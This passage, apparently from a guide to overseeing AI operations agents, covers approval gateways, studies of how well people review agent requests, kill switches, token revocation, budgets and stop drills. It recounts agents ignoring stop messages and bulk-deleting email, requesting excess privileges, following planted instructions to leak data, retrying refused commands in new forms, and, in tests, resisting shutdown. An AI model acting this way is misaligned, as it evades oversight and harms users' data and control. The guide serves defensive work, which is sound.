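| Propose (draft a change, run a rehearsal) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
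| Act (change something) | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The agent can propose changes without approval, even in production, because a draft changes nothing until a person accepts it. Podala Narasimha suggests pairing every tool that acts with one that only proposes, so that most repairs go through this review and leave a history that staff can use to roll them back. The agent can't delete anything in production, even with approval, so a tired reviewer can't allow a deletion by mistake. Someone who needs to delete a production volume can do it from their own account.

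The table has no column for reach. Patching one application host and patching all 40 at once both count as acting in production. He and Yu include reach in a score for each proposed action:

*risk = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU*

*B* is the blast radius, meaning the resources, services and network zones that the action affects. *P* is the extra privilege the action needs, *D* is the sensitivity of the data involved, *I* is the difficulty of undoing the action, and *U* is the uncertainty of the evidence behind it. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers tune by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgments, erring on the side of more review.

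A sum can hide one serious problem among several small ones. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 4 and weighted equally. Deleting one small volume might score 1 for reach and 4 for irreversibility, for a total of 5. Switching off a feature on several services, which someone could reverse in a minute, might also total 5, with 3 for reach and 2 for uncertainty. He and Yu address this by letting the rules for a type of action require more review than its score would. In their example, the system rejects any attempt to open remote login to the whole internet.

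The operator of 60 hosts can decide which actions need approval without a formula. The agent may list packages and patch the test hosts without asking. One approval covers the whole plan for the 40 application hosts, because the operator watches the work and can reverse a bad update. Each database host needs its own approval. The gateway blocks any volume deletion, no matter who approves it.

### How products ask

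Vendors generally let customers choose how often an agent asks. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, described earlier, asks by default.

Hermes, an agent that people run on their own or their employer's computers, asks for approval less often. According to Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*, the software compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns. In the default "smart" mode, a second language model approves low-risk matches, refuses clearly dangerous ones and passes doubtful ones to the user. In manual mode, the user decides on every match. Hermes always refuses a few commands, such as wiping a physical disk, even if the user has told it to allow everything. Nous Research warns that users' own refusal rules guard against an agent's honest mistakes, but that stopping a hostile agent requires real isolation.

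Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would send these decisions to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic justified the change with some of the best available data on how people review requests.

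### What an approval request should show

Suppose that the agent wants to update the first database host on Tuesday night. The gateway holds the request and shows the operator this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Patching agent, under Tuesday's change record |
| Command | `apt-get install shopdb=4.2.2` |
| Target | `db-1`, production |
| Reason, as written by the agent | Monthly security update |
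| Dry run | Upgrades two packages, removes none, restarts the database |
| Rollback | Reinstall 4.2.1, about ten minutes; if the update damages data, restore the 21:40 backup |
| Expires | 22:20 |

Podala Narasimha's gateway shows who made the request and why, the exact arguments, and a dry run listing the changes the command would make. It should also show the target and the rollback plan, since ordinary change requests already include them.

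The dry run is especially useful because a command's name can mislead people. The developer who lost a database in July would have seen a command called `diff`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. Some reports had both problems. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. If a script has no dry run, the agent can run it on a test host first and show the operator what changed.

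An approval should cover only the command the operator saw. Podala Narasimha's gateway calculates a hash from the tool and its arguments and ties the approval to it. If the agent then changes the version or the host, the hash no longer matches and the gateway blocks the command. But the hash of `python3 setup.py` stays the same when somebody edits the script, so the hash should also cover the script's contents.

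Approvals also go out of date, so Podala Narasimha makes them expire. He and Yu also tie each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, then check just before execution that the system is still in roughly the same state. If the operator approves the update at 22:10 and another database host fails at 22:12, the gateway should require a new approval.

If nobody answers an approval request, the gateway should refuse the action. Hermes does this after 300 seconds by default. Refusing can prolong an outage at night, but operators can use break-glass access in that case.

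### Why the agent's summary is not enough

In the sample request, the agent writes only the reason. The gateway fills in the rest from its own records, so the operator can compare the agent's reason with the command.

Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and a classifier caught the mismatch. A reviewer who saw only the description "Setting up billing access" would probably have approved the action, even though the description was fair. If an agent is following a planted instruction, its summary may be deliberately reassuring.

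Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier for a similar reason. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. People may be easier or harder to persuade than a model. Still, there is no good reason to rely on the agent's description of a command when the gateway has the original.

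Sometimes even the exact command doesn't give a reviewer enough information to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the request doesn't show the earlier step that put the full rows in the file. An operations agent could do the same with a diagnostic file that contains customers' details.

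One solution is a screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps. That sentence comes from a separate record of the agent's tool calls, and the reviewer can open the entries it is based on.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August post, while its earlier post gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic suggests that many people approve requests without reading them, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them.

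A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Telling the two apart by their approval rates would take a very large number of requests. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence of carelessness, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design.

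Users' settings are better evidence of whether they want to be asked at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a permission request. Most of those rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks off. That may be sensible when working on a disposable copy of some code, but much less so on a laptop that holds production keys.

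Review habits also change with experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users may be watching the agent's overall direction instead of judging each step. But interruptions may have risen partly because someone who is never asked for approval can object only by interrupting. The users who reached 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

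Watching and interrupting suits the patching agent, but not an agent that could delete a volume in seconds.

### Testing reviewers with dangerous requests

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can leave people with the demanding work of monitoring the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of later research found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. An operator who approves an agent's requests while answering email is dividing their attention in the same way.

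To find out how carefully people review requests, researchers have to know which ones are dangerous. In a coding study by Anthropic, the software therefore replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

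The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have approved so many requests. Anthropic does not say how it chose the moment for the dangerous request, so the testers who saw it late may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

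Anthropic was promoting its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that no command there could do harm. An engineer responsible for a real database would surely refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even a much higher rate would leave many approved.

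Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request helps reviewers. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four screens. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
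| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, by 7.9 percentage points over the plain log after adjustment, but this may be due to chance because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such malicious requests with either screen.

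Better information also has drawbacks. Reviewers with the best screen took twice as long as those with the short description and found the work more demanding. They also refused 17 of 120 harmless requests, compared with 10 for those with the short description.

Given only a short description, these volunteers caught 45% of malicious requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the people and commands differed. Malicious requests were also much more frequent for the volunteers, making up half the requests they saw, while the testers saw only one in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they would be for an operations team.

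Other research suggests that people often don't realise how little they have checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though the share of defects they found varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

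An organisation can't assume that its most careful code reviewers will also be careful when an agent asks to run a command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is too small to be reliable.

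Knowing about accidents doesn't seem to make developers review more carefully either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more accidents and approve more. The survey relied on self-reports, and few people like to admit carelessness, so the true figures could be higher.

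### When one in ten gets through

A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests would be much better than the average person in either experiment. Suppose that an agent makes five harmful requests over a year and the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so:

*chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%*

The chance rises to 75% if reviewers catch 75.8%, as they did on the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, and to nearly 100% at the 13.6% from Anthropic's test.

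Real mistakes are not independent. An operator who doesn't know what Prisma does to a shadow database will make the same mistake each time. In the extreme case, there would be a 10% chance that all five harmful requests get through and a 90% chance that none does. The average would still be half a harmful request, the same as with independent mistakes. If one bad command is enough to destroy the data, the company is better off when the mistakes happen together, because it has more years without a mistake.

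A second approver is more useful if they check something different from the first, for example by looking up what the command does while the first checks the target. If each approver catches 90% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, and the chance that at least one of five harmful requests gets through falls from 41% with one approver to about 5% with two. But two colleagues looking at the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other to read it properly.

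After a refusal, an agent may also try slightly different commands with the same effect, and the reviewer has to catch every one. Podala Narasimha's gateway hands the problem to a person after its own rules have refused the agent repeatedly, and it should count refusals by people too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. An operator who refuses a request to delete a log file could then rule out deleting logs for the rest of the session.

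### Do fewer and better requests help?

A common and plausible explanation for poor review is that approval requests are badly designed. On this view, people would pay attention if the agent requested approval for only a few important actions and explained them well. There is stronger evidence for improving the requests than for reducing their number.

The main evidence that better requests help reviewers comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which reviewers approved 55% of malicious requests on the worst screen and 24% on the best. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were also less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. A diff gives people something specific to check, but careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

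In Anthropic's test, the testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later. This decline is the best evidence for sending reviewers fewer requests. But fatigue can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, because they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. Fewer requests might prevent the decline, but reviewers who kept to the early rate would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands.

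A preregistered experiment also counts against the idea that fewer approval requests are enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

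| Group | Average number of requests | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model filtered the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second group received almost half as many requests as the first, and seven of its ten requests concerned unwanted actions, yet it blocked no more of them than the first group did. The third group, which did worst, chose "ask" for 81% of its rules but approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. The group that decided everything approved only 40% of the same seven actions. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they were already protected, but Yan's data do not establish the reason.

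Some of these actions were hardly dangerous. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the help. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment can't show what happens to an engineer who gets 200 a day. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. But the results show that making fewer requests doesn't automatically lead people to review the rest more carefully.

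On the invented fleet, fewer requests would save time anyway. If the agent runs four commands on each of the 44 production hosts and asks about every one, the operator gets 176 requests on Tuesday night. At 16 seconds each, they would take about 47 minutes, in a window with no time to spare, and 126 of them would come after the fiftieth. If the agent instead asks once for the plan and once for each database host, the operator gets five requests. The operator approves the plan in the afternoon, when there is time to read it properly.

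The single approval also matters more, because an error in the plan could reach all 40 application hosts, whereas a bad command for one host affects only that host. The gateway's check after each host limits the damage. The reviewer should use some of the time saved to do a dry run of the whole plan.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, although its own testers caught so few dangerous commands. That recommendation could still be sound if an engineer who sees five well-prepared requests a month reviews them far better than a tester who sees fifty in an afternoon. None of these experiments tested that. The reviewers were volunteers, paid testers and people from outside the industry, not operations engineers deciding on rare changes to systems they are responsible for.

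A team can test its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method. The gateway occasionally shows a reviewer a dangerous request, which it will never run, and records the answer. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, and the gateway should reveal each one straight afterwards so that nobody investigates a fake attack. One test a month gives only a rough estimate, since a team that catches nine out of 12 in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But if reviewers keep approving one kind of planted request, the team should stop relying on approval for that kind of action and remove the agent's permission to take it.

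## How does a kill switch work, and when is it too late?

Reviewers let some harmful requests through, and an agent can also do harm with actions that need no approval. Once a harmful action has run, the operator can only prevent further ones. A kill switch stops the agent without its cooperation, but the agent may take many actions before somebody uses it.

### Stopping an agent by asking

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to stop an agent by sending it messages. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in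 which the software condenses the context to make room for more, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk. At 18:00 she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it by killing every process there.

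Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. Yue gives no number in the messages these accounts quote.

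OpenClaw had a stop command, but it depended on the exact wording. According to release notes published just after the incident, version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a task (OpenClaw, 2026). The software therefore probably treated at least two of Yue's messages as ordinary messages when she sent them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that, by default, an ordinary message only guides the running task the next time the software calls the model. The model may or may not act on it.

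The current list of phrases is much longer and includes all three of Yue's orders. A phrase still works only if it is the whole message, so "please stop deleting my email" might not stop the agent. A button would be safer, since people in a panic don't choose their words carefully. The same page tells users to ask the agent to kill commands running in the background, which doesn't help if the agent is ignoring requests.

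### Five places to stop an agent

The operator of the 60 hosts can stop the patching agent in five places. The speeds in the table are estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | Speed | What keeps running | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Seconds, or when the current tool call ends | The current command, background processes and perhaps sub-agents | The agent continues from the same context |
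| End its process | Seconds | Commands on other hosts, scheduled jobs, sub-agents elsewhere | Someone restarts the agent, which may have lost its place |
| Block it at the gateway | Seconds | Commands that the gateway has already passed on | The operator lifts the block, and the agent checks each host again |
| Revoke its credentials | Seconds to an hour or more | Anything that still accepts the old tokens | Someone issues new credentials |
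| Cut its network | Seconds for new connections, sometimes longer for open ones | The agent's own process and commands on the hosts | Someone restores the route after checking the agent |

Pausing is the least disruptive method, but it works only if the agent's own software carries out the command. Ending the process worked for Yue because everything ran on one computer. On a cluster, other software may restart the agent. Kubernetes, for example, normally replaces a program that stops, so Podala Narasimha's kill switch also sets the number of copies to zero.

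The operator of the invented fleet should block the gateway first, because every change passes through it. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the agent's identity there and at the identity provider is enough, even if its process keeps running. That is true only if the agent has no other route, and the PocketOS agent had one, so the operator should then revoke the credentials and cut the network. Ending the process can usually wait until someone has saved the agent's context and logs, because they may be the quickest way to find out what it was doing.

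In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the agent must not be able to tamper with the switch. The patching agent cannot have an account on the gateway, permission to edit the firewall or any way to raise its own limits. The machines that host these controls are already on the excluded list.

An agent can also undo a stop by accident. Many operations agents restart failed services, and one that monitors the patching agent's process may find it down and start it again. To prevent this, no agent's list of services to restart should include another agent.

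### Why a revoked token may still work

Okta, which sells identity software, documents a manual kill switch for AI agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Strange behaviour by the agent does not trigger these steps. Okta plans to add automatic triggers but, according to its support page, no current release includes them. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure.

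After all three steps, the agent can't get new tokens. The ones it already has keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

This delay comes from how services check tokens. A token often carries a signature and an expiry time, which a service can check quickly without contacting the issuer, even when the issuer is down. But this check doesn't show whether the issuer has since withdrawn the token. Access tokens from Microsoft's identity service last one hour by default. Microsoft says that without a faster signal, its Azure DevOps service could take up to an hour to detect that a user's account had been deleted.

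Services can detect a revocation sooner in several ways. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes services that check a token's status with the issuer, and a proposal for a public list of revoked tokens, which never became a standard. Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation, in which the issuer sends services a signal when, for example, an administrator disables an account. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made the service less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

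These signals do not reach every service. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that only some Microsoft 365 services use continuous access evaluation. An operations agent would normally run as a service principal, an identity that software uses instead of a person's account, so its operator needs to know which services respond to the signal. The simplest way to find out is to revoke a test token and then try it on each service.

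None of this matters much on the invented fleet, where the gateway holds the token and can refuse the agent's next request within seconds.

### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

An agent can give parts of its task to sub-agents, which may have their own processes and tokens. In Anthropic's Claude Code, one key combination cancels the current output and another kills the background sub-agents. Operators must press the second one twice within three seconds, so those who have never used it will probably get it wrong at first.

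According to OpenClaw, its `/stop` command also cancels the sub-agents, but a lower-level abort command can leave them running. If `/stop` fails to cancel some of them, it reports how many. Every stop command should report this number, because an operator who sees "stopped" will stop monitoring the agents.

On Cloudflare's platform, a sub-agent that has been forcibly stopped starts again the next time its parent calls it, with its stored data intact, so the operator has to stop the parent first. A gateway can avoid this problem by recording each sub-agent's parent, so that one block covers the parent and all its sub-agents.

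Stopped work can also resume later. Version 2026.9.2 of OpenClaw resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026). This is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency stop it could restart the task the operator killed. Scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, behaved similarly in February 2026. In a notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a task missed while the app was closed would run automatically when the user reopened the app.

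The operator should clear the agent's queue and schedule before restarting it, and delete any jobs it has placed on other hosts.

### How many actions get through

A simple formula estimates how much an agent does before a stop takes effect:

*actions after the first fault = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)*

Suppose an agent makes ten changes a minute. The operator takes two minutes to notice that something is wrong and another minute to decide to stop the agent.

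| Stopping method | Time to take effect | Actions after the first fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a token with 15 minutes left to expire | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Block the agent at the gateway | 5 seconds | 31 |
| Limit the agent to 10 changes in advance | Does not depend on the operator | At most 10 |

If the token had a full hour left, the first figure would be 630. The gateway block removes most of the delay, but even an instant switch would let 30 actions through, because people need three minutes to notice and decide. Improving detection would now help more than speeding up the switch. If an alert arrived after 30 seconds and the operator could stop the agent without asking anyone, they might decide in ten seconds, and only seven or eight actions would get through.

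The number of actions is only a rough guide to the damage. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) uses a similar formula for mobile phone networks, where one company's agent may keep using another company's faulty tool. The affected part of the network grows with how often the agent uses the tool and how long the fault goes unreported. The paper calls the result a lower bound because a bad setting can also affect everything that depends on it. For example, a single change to the identity host's address could affect all 60 machines if it is made in a shared settings file instead of on one machine.

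The formula also leaves out the first action. At PocketOS, that action was the deletion, which took nine seconds, and a manual switch could not be relied on to stop it. Only a control in place before the request helps in such a case.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The first two delays in the formula can be much longer than three minutes. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because it did not stop a faulty program for about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary trading software with no AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

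Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function there. The old function could no longer detect when an order was complete, because Knight had moved the part that kept count. It kept sending orders to the market and produced four million trades from 212 customer orders.

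From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function and reported an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building in one account, but the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

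Deciding took even longer, because Knight had no procedure telling staff what to do in such an incident. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team instead looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and made things worse. An operator may be just as tempted to repair a misbehaving agent while it runs. Stopping it first is usually safer, because a wrong guess about the cause then can't add to the damage so quickly.

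Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, so a limit that blocked further orders could have ended the incident before anyone had time to react. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

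Automatic limits outside Knight did work that day. Mary Schapiro, who led the SEC, said that recently adopted circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply and had helped limit the impact, in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). These circuit breakers were part of the market, so they did not depend on Knight's staff or software.

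### Budgets and circuit breakers

A budget limits how much an agent may do before a person renews the budget. Podala Narasimha suggests budgets for tool calls, changes in a given period, text the model processes and money spent. A circuit breaker stops the agent when results look bad. Podala Narasimha's breaker opens after repeated failed repairs, after repeated refusals by the gateway, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. Podala Narasimha considers runaway repair loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

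A budget is easy to set too low. If each of Tuesday's 44 hosts needs one installation and one restart, patching them all takes 88 changes, and a cap of ten for the whole night would stop the agent after five hosts. The gateway can instead cap unchecked changes. The count rises with each installation or restart and returns to zero when the host passes its health check. If the agent patches one host at a time, a cap of two allows normal work and stops a faulty loop after two changes.

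This arrangement misses a bad patch whose faults appear late, because the host passes its check and the count returns to zero. The team therefore also needs a circuit breaker on the whole shop's error rate, which would stop the agent after about three bad hosts.

Different actions need different budgets, and the budget for deleting volumes is already zero. Sub-agents should share their parent's budget. Otherwise an agent with a cap of ten could start five sub-agents and make another 50 changes through them.

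The gateway has to count the agent's actions, because an agent that keeps its own count may lose track during compaction, as Yue's agent lost its instruction. To set the limits, the team can replay the logs from earlier patch nights and see how often each limit would have stopped legitimate work.

### What a stop can break

An agent is often partway through a task when the operator stops it. A database migration, for example, may add a new column, copy data into it and delete the old one. If the agent stops halfway through copying, the old version of the application may still work while the new one is missing half its data. PostgreSQL, a common database, can group most steps of this kind into one transaction and undo them all if the connection fails. MySQL, also common, makes each change to a table's structure permanent immediately, so someone has to work out which steps ran.

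A kill switch can also leave locks behind. Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from text files, locks its records while it makes changes so that two people can't make conflicting ones. If somebody kills it partway, the lock may remain and block later changes. A person can remove the lock, but must first make sure no other copy of Terraform is still running. Application hosts can also be left out of service. If somebody stops an agent after it has taken a host out of service to patch it, the host will stay that way until someone notices.

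A stop can also interrupt a repair that was working. If the agent has restarted two of three failed services during an outage, the operator has to finish the job, and may first spend ten minutes finding out what the agent had already done. To make that easier, the gateway can record each change before it runs, along with the command to undo it. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system whose agent must write an undo script for every action it proposes. The script goes into the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Someone should test such scripts in advance, because an agent that was wrong about a change may also be wrong about how to reverse it.

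A kill switch can cut off more than the agent. Vallabhaneni and colleagues have their system test protective actions on a simulated copy of the network so that it doesn't isolate the network's only DNS or login server. A kill switch needs the same check. For instance, disabling an authorization server in Okta could also lock out any other software that gets its tokens there, so an agent should have its own authorization server.

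### How sure should the operator be?

Some alarms will be false. In a test on recorded network data, the intrusion detector SENTINEL-RL detected 87% of the attacks, and 91% of the attacks it reported were real. A detector for faulty agents could do better or worse. At the same accuracy, about one in 11 automatic stops would be unnecessary, and the switch would still miss some real faults.

An operator doesn't need to be certain before stopping an agent. If *p* is the chance that something is really wrong, stopping is worthwhile when

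*p × damage prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a real fault and a false alarm wastes 20 minutes of work. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if a real fault would take more than three hours to fix. A bad change to 40 application hosts could easily take that long. On an ordinary patch night, a false alarm does little harm because the remaining hosts can wait, so the operator should stop the agent early. During an outage, a false alarm does more harm because the shop stays closed while people check the agent.

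Operators also need to know that nobody will blame them for a reasonable false alarm. If the last person who stopped the agent had to explain it to several managers, the next one will wait for more evidence while the agent keeps making changes.

### Full stop or read-only

False alarms are less of a problem if the gateway refuses only the agent's writes and still accepts its reads, instead of cutting it off completely. The agent can still check the state of each host and list what it left unfinished, and the operator can restore its write access in seconds if nothing was wrong. Vallabhaneni and colleagues have a similar fallback, a switch that returns the whole system to simple rule-based logging in less than a minute, without a restart, although none of their reported experiments timed it.

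Read-only access suits an agent that has made an honest mistake. If an attacker may be directing the agent, the operator should stop it completely and reconstruct events from the log host. With read-only access, the agent could go on reading customers' details and sending them elsewhere, and it could give the operator a false account of what it had done. The fastest safe procedure is probably to block all writes at the first sign of trouble, then spend a minute deciding whether to block reads as well.

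Blocking every write can leave a host half-patched. The gateway could still let the agent restore the previous version on that host, as it does near the end of a change window, but it should do so only when nobody suspects an attack. A person can always restore it instead.

Returning an agent to normal operation should take longer than stopping it. In the design by Sharma and colleagues, a restricted tool has to pass through a monitored stage before it regains full trust. On the invented fleet, the agent could patch one test host, then one application host with the operator watching, before it returned to the full list. The team should also know what went wrong by then, because restarting the agent with the same prompt, credentials and planted log line would probably produce the same result.

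### Drills

A rehearsal is the only way to measure the delays in the formula. The team can run one on the test hosts:

1. A colleague has the agent add a line to a scratch file on one test host every six seconds, and doesn't tell the operator when this will start.
2. The operator notices the repeated writes and stops the agent from wherever they would normally be, which may mean from a phone.
3. The colleague counts the lines that the agent added after the first one, and reads the times of the alert, the decision and the block from the logs.
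4. The colleague tries the agent's old tokens and looks for sub-agents and scheduled jobs that survived.
5. The team restarts the agent, checks that the stopped task does not resume, and removes the scratch file and any test settings.

If the operator finds 90 lines instead of the expected 31, the stop took about nine minutes instead of three. The log times show whether the alert was late, the operator hesitated or the block was slow. If the operator could not find the right page on a phone, the team has discovered the problem Yue had with her inbox before it causes damage.

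In a harder drill, the team stops the agent in the middle of an installation and times how long it takes to repair the host. In another, the identity host is down, so operators can't log in to the gateway to use the switch there. The person who designed the switch should sometimes sit out the drill, since they may be on holiday when the switch is needed.

Drills should test whether the switch would stop a realistic fault, because a switch can work as designed and still not stop the sub-agent causing the trouble. The SEC's press release on the Knight case criticised the firm for listing its existing controls and checking that they worked as intended, instead of asking how its order router might malfunction.

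The drill itself can cause an accident if nobody cleans up afterwards. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved. But it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and less than ten months later its order router sent some.

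## What do the limits cost operators, and how can the cost be reduced?

Every limit on the agent takes up staff time, including drills. The operator answers approval requests and asks colleagues for access that a narrow credential doesn't give. At night, a service can stay down while the agent waits for somebody to wake up. The company also pays for test machines that serve no customers, and somebody has to patch the excluded hosts by hand.

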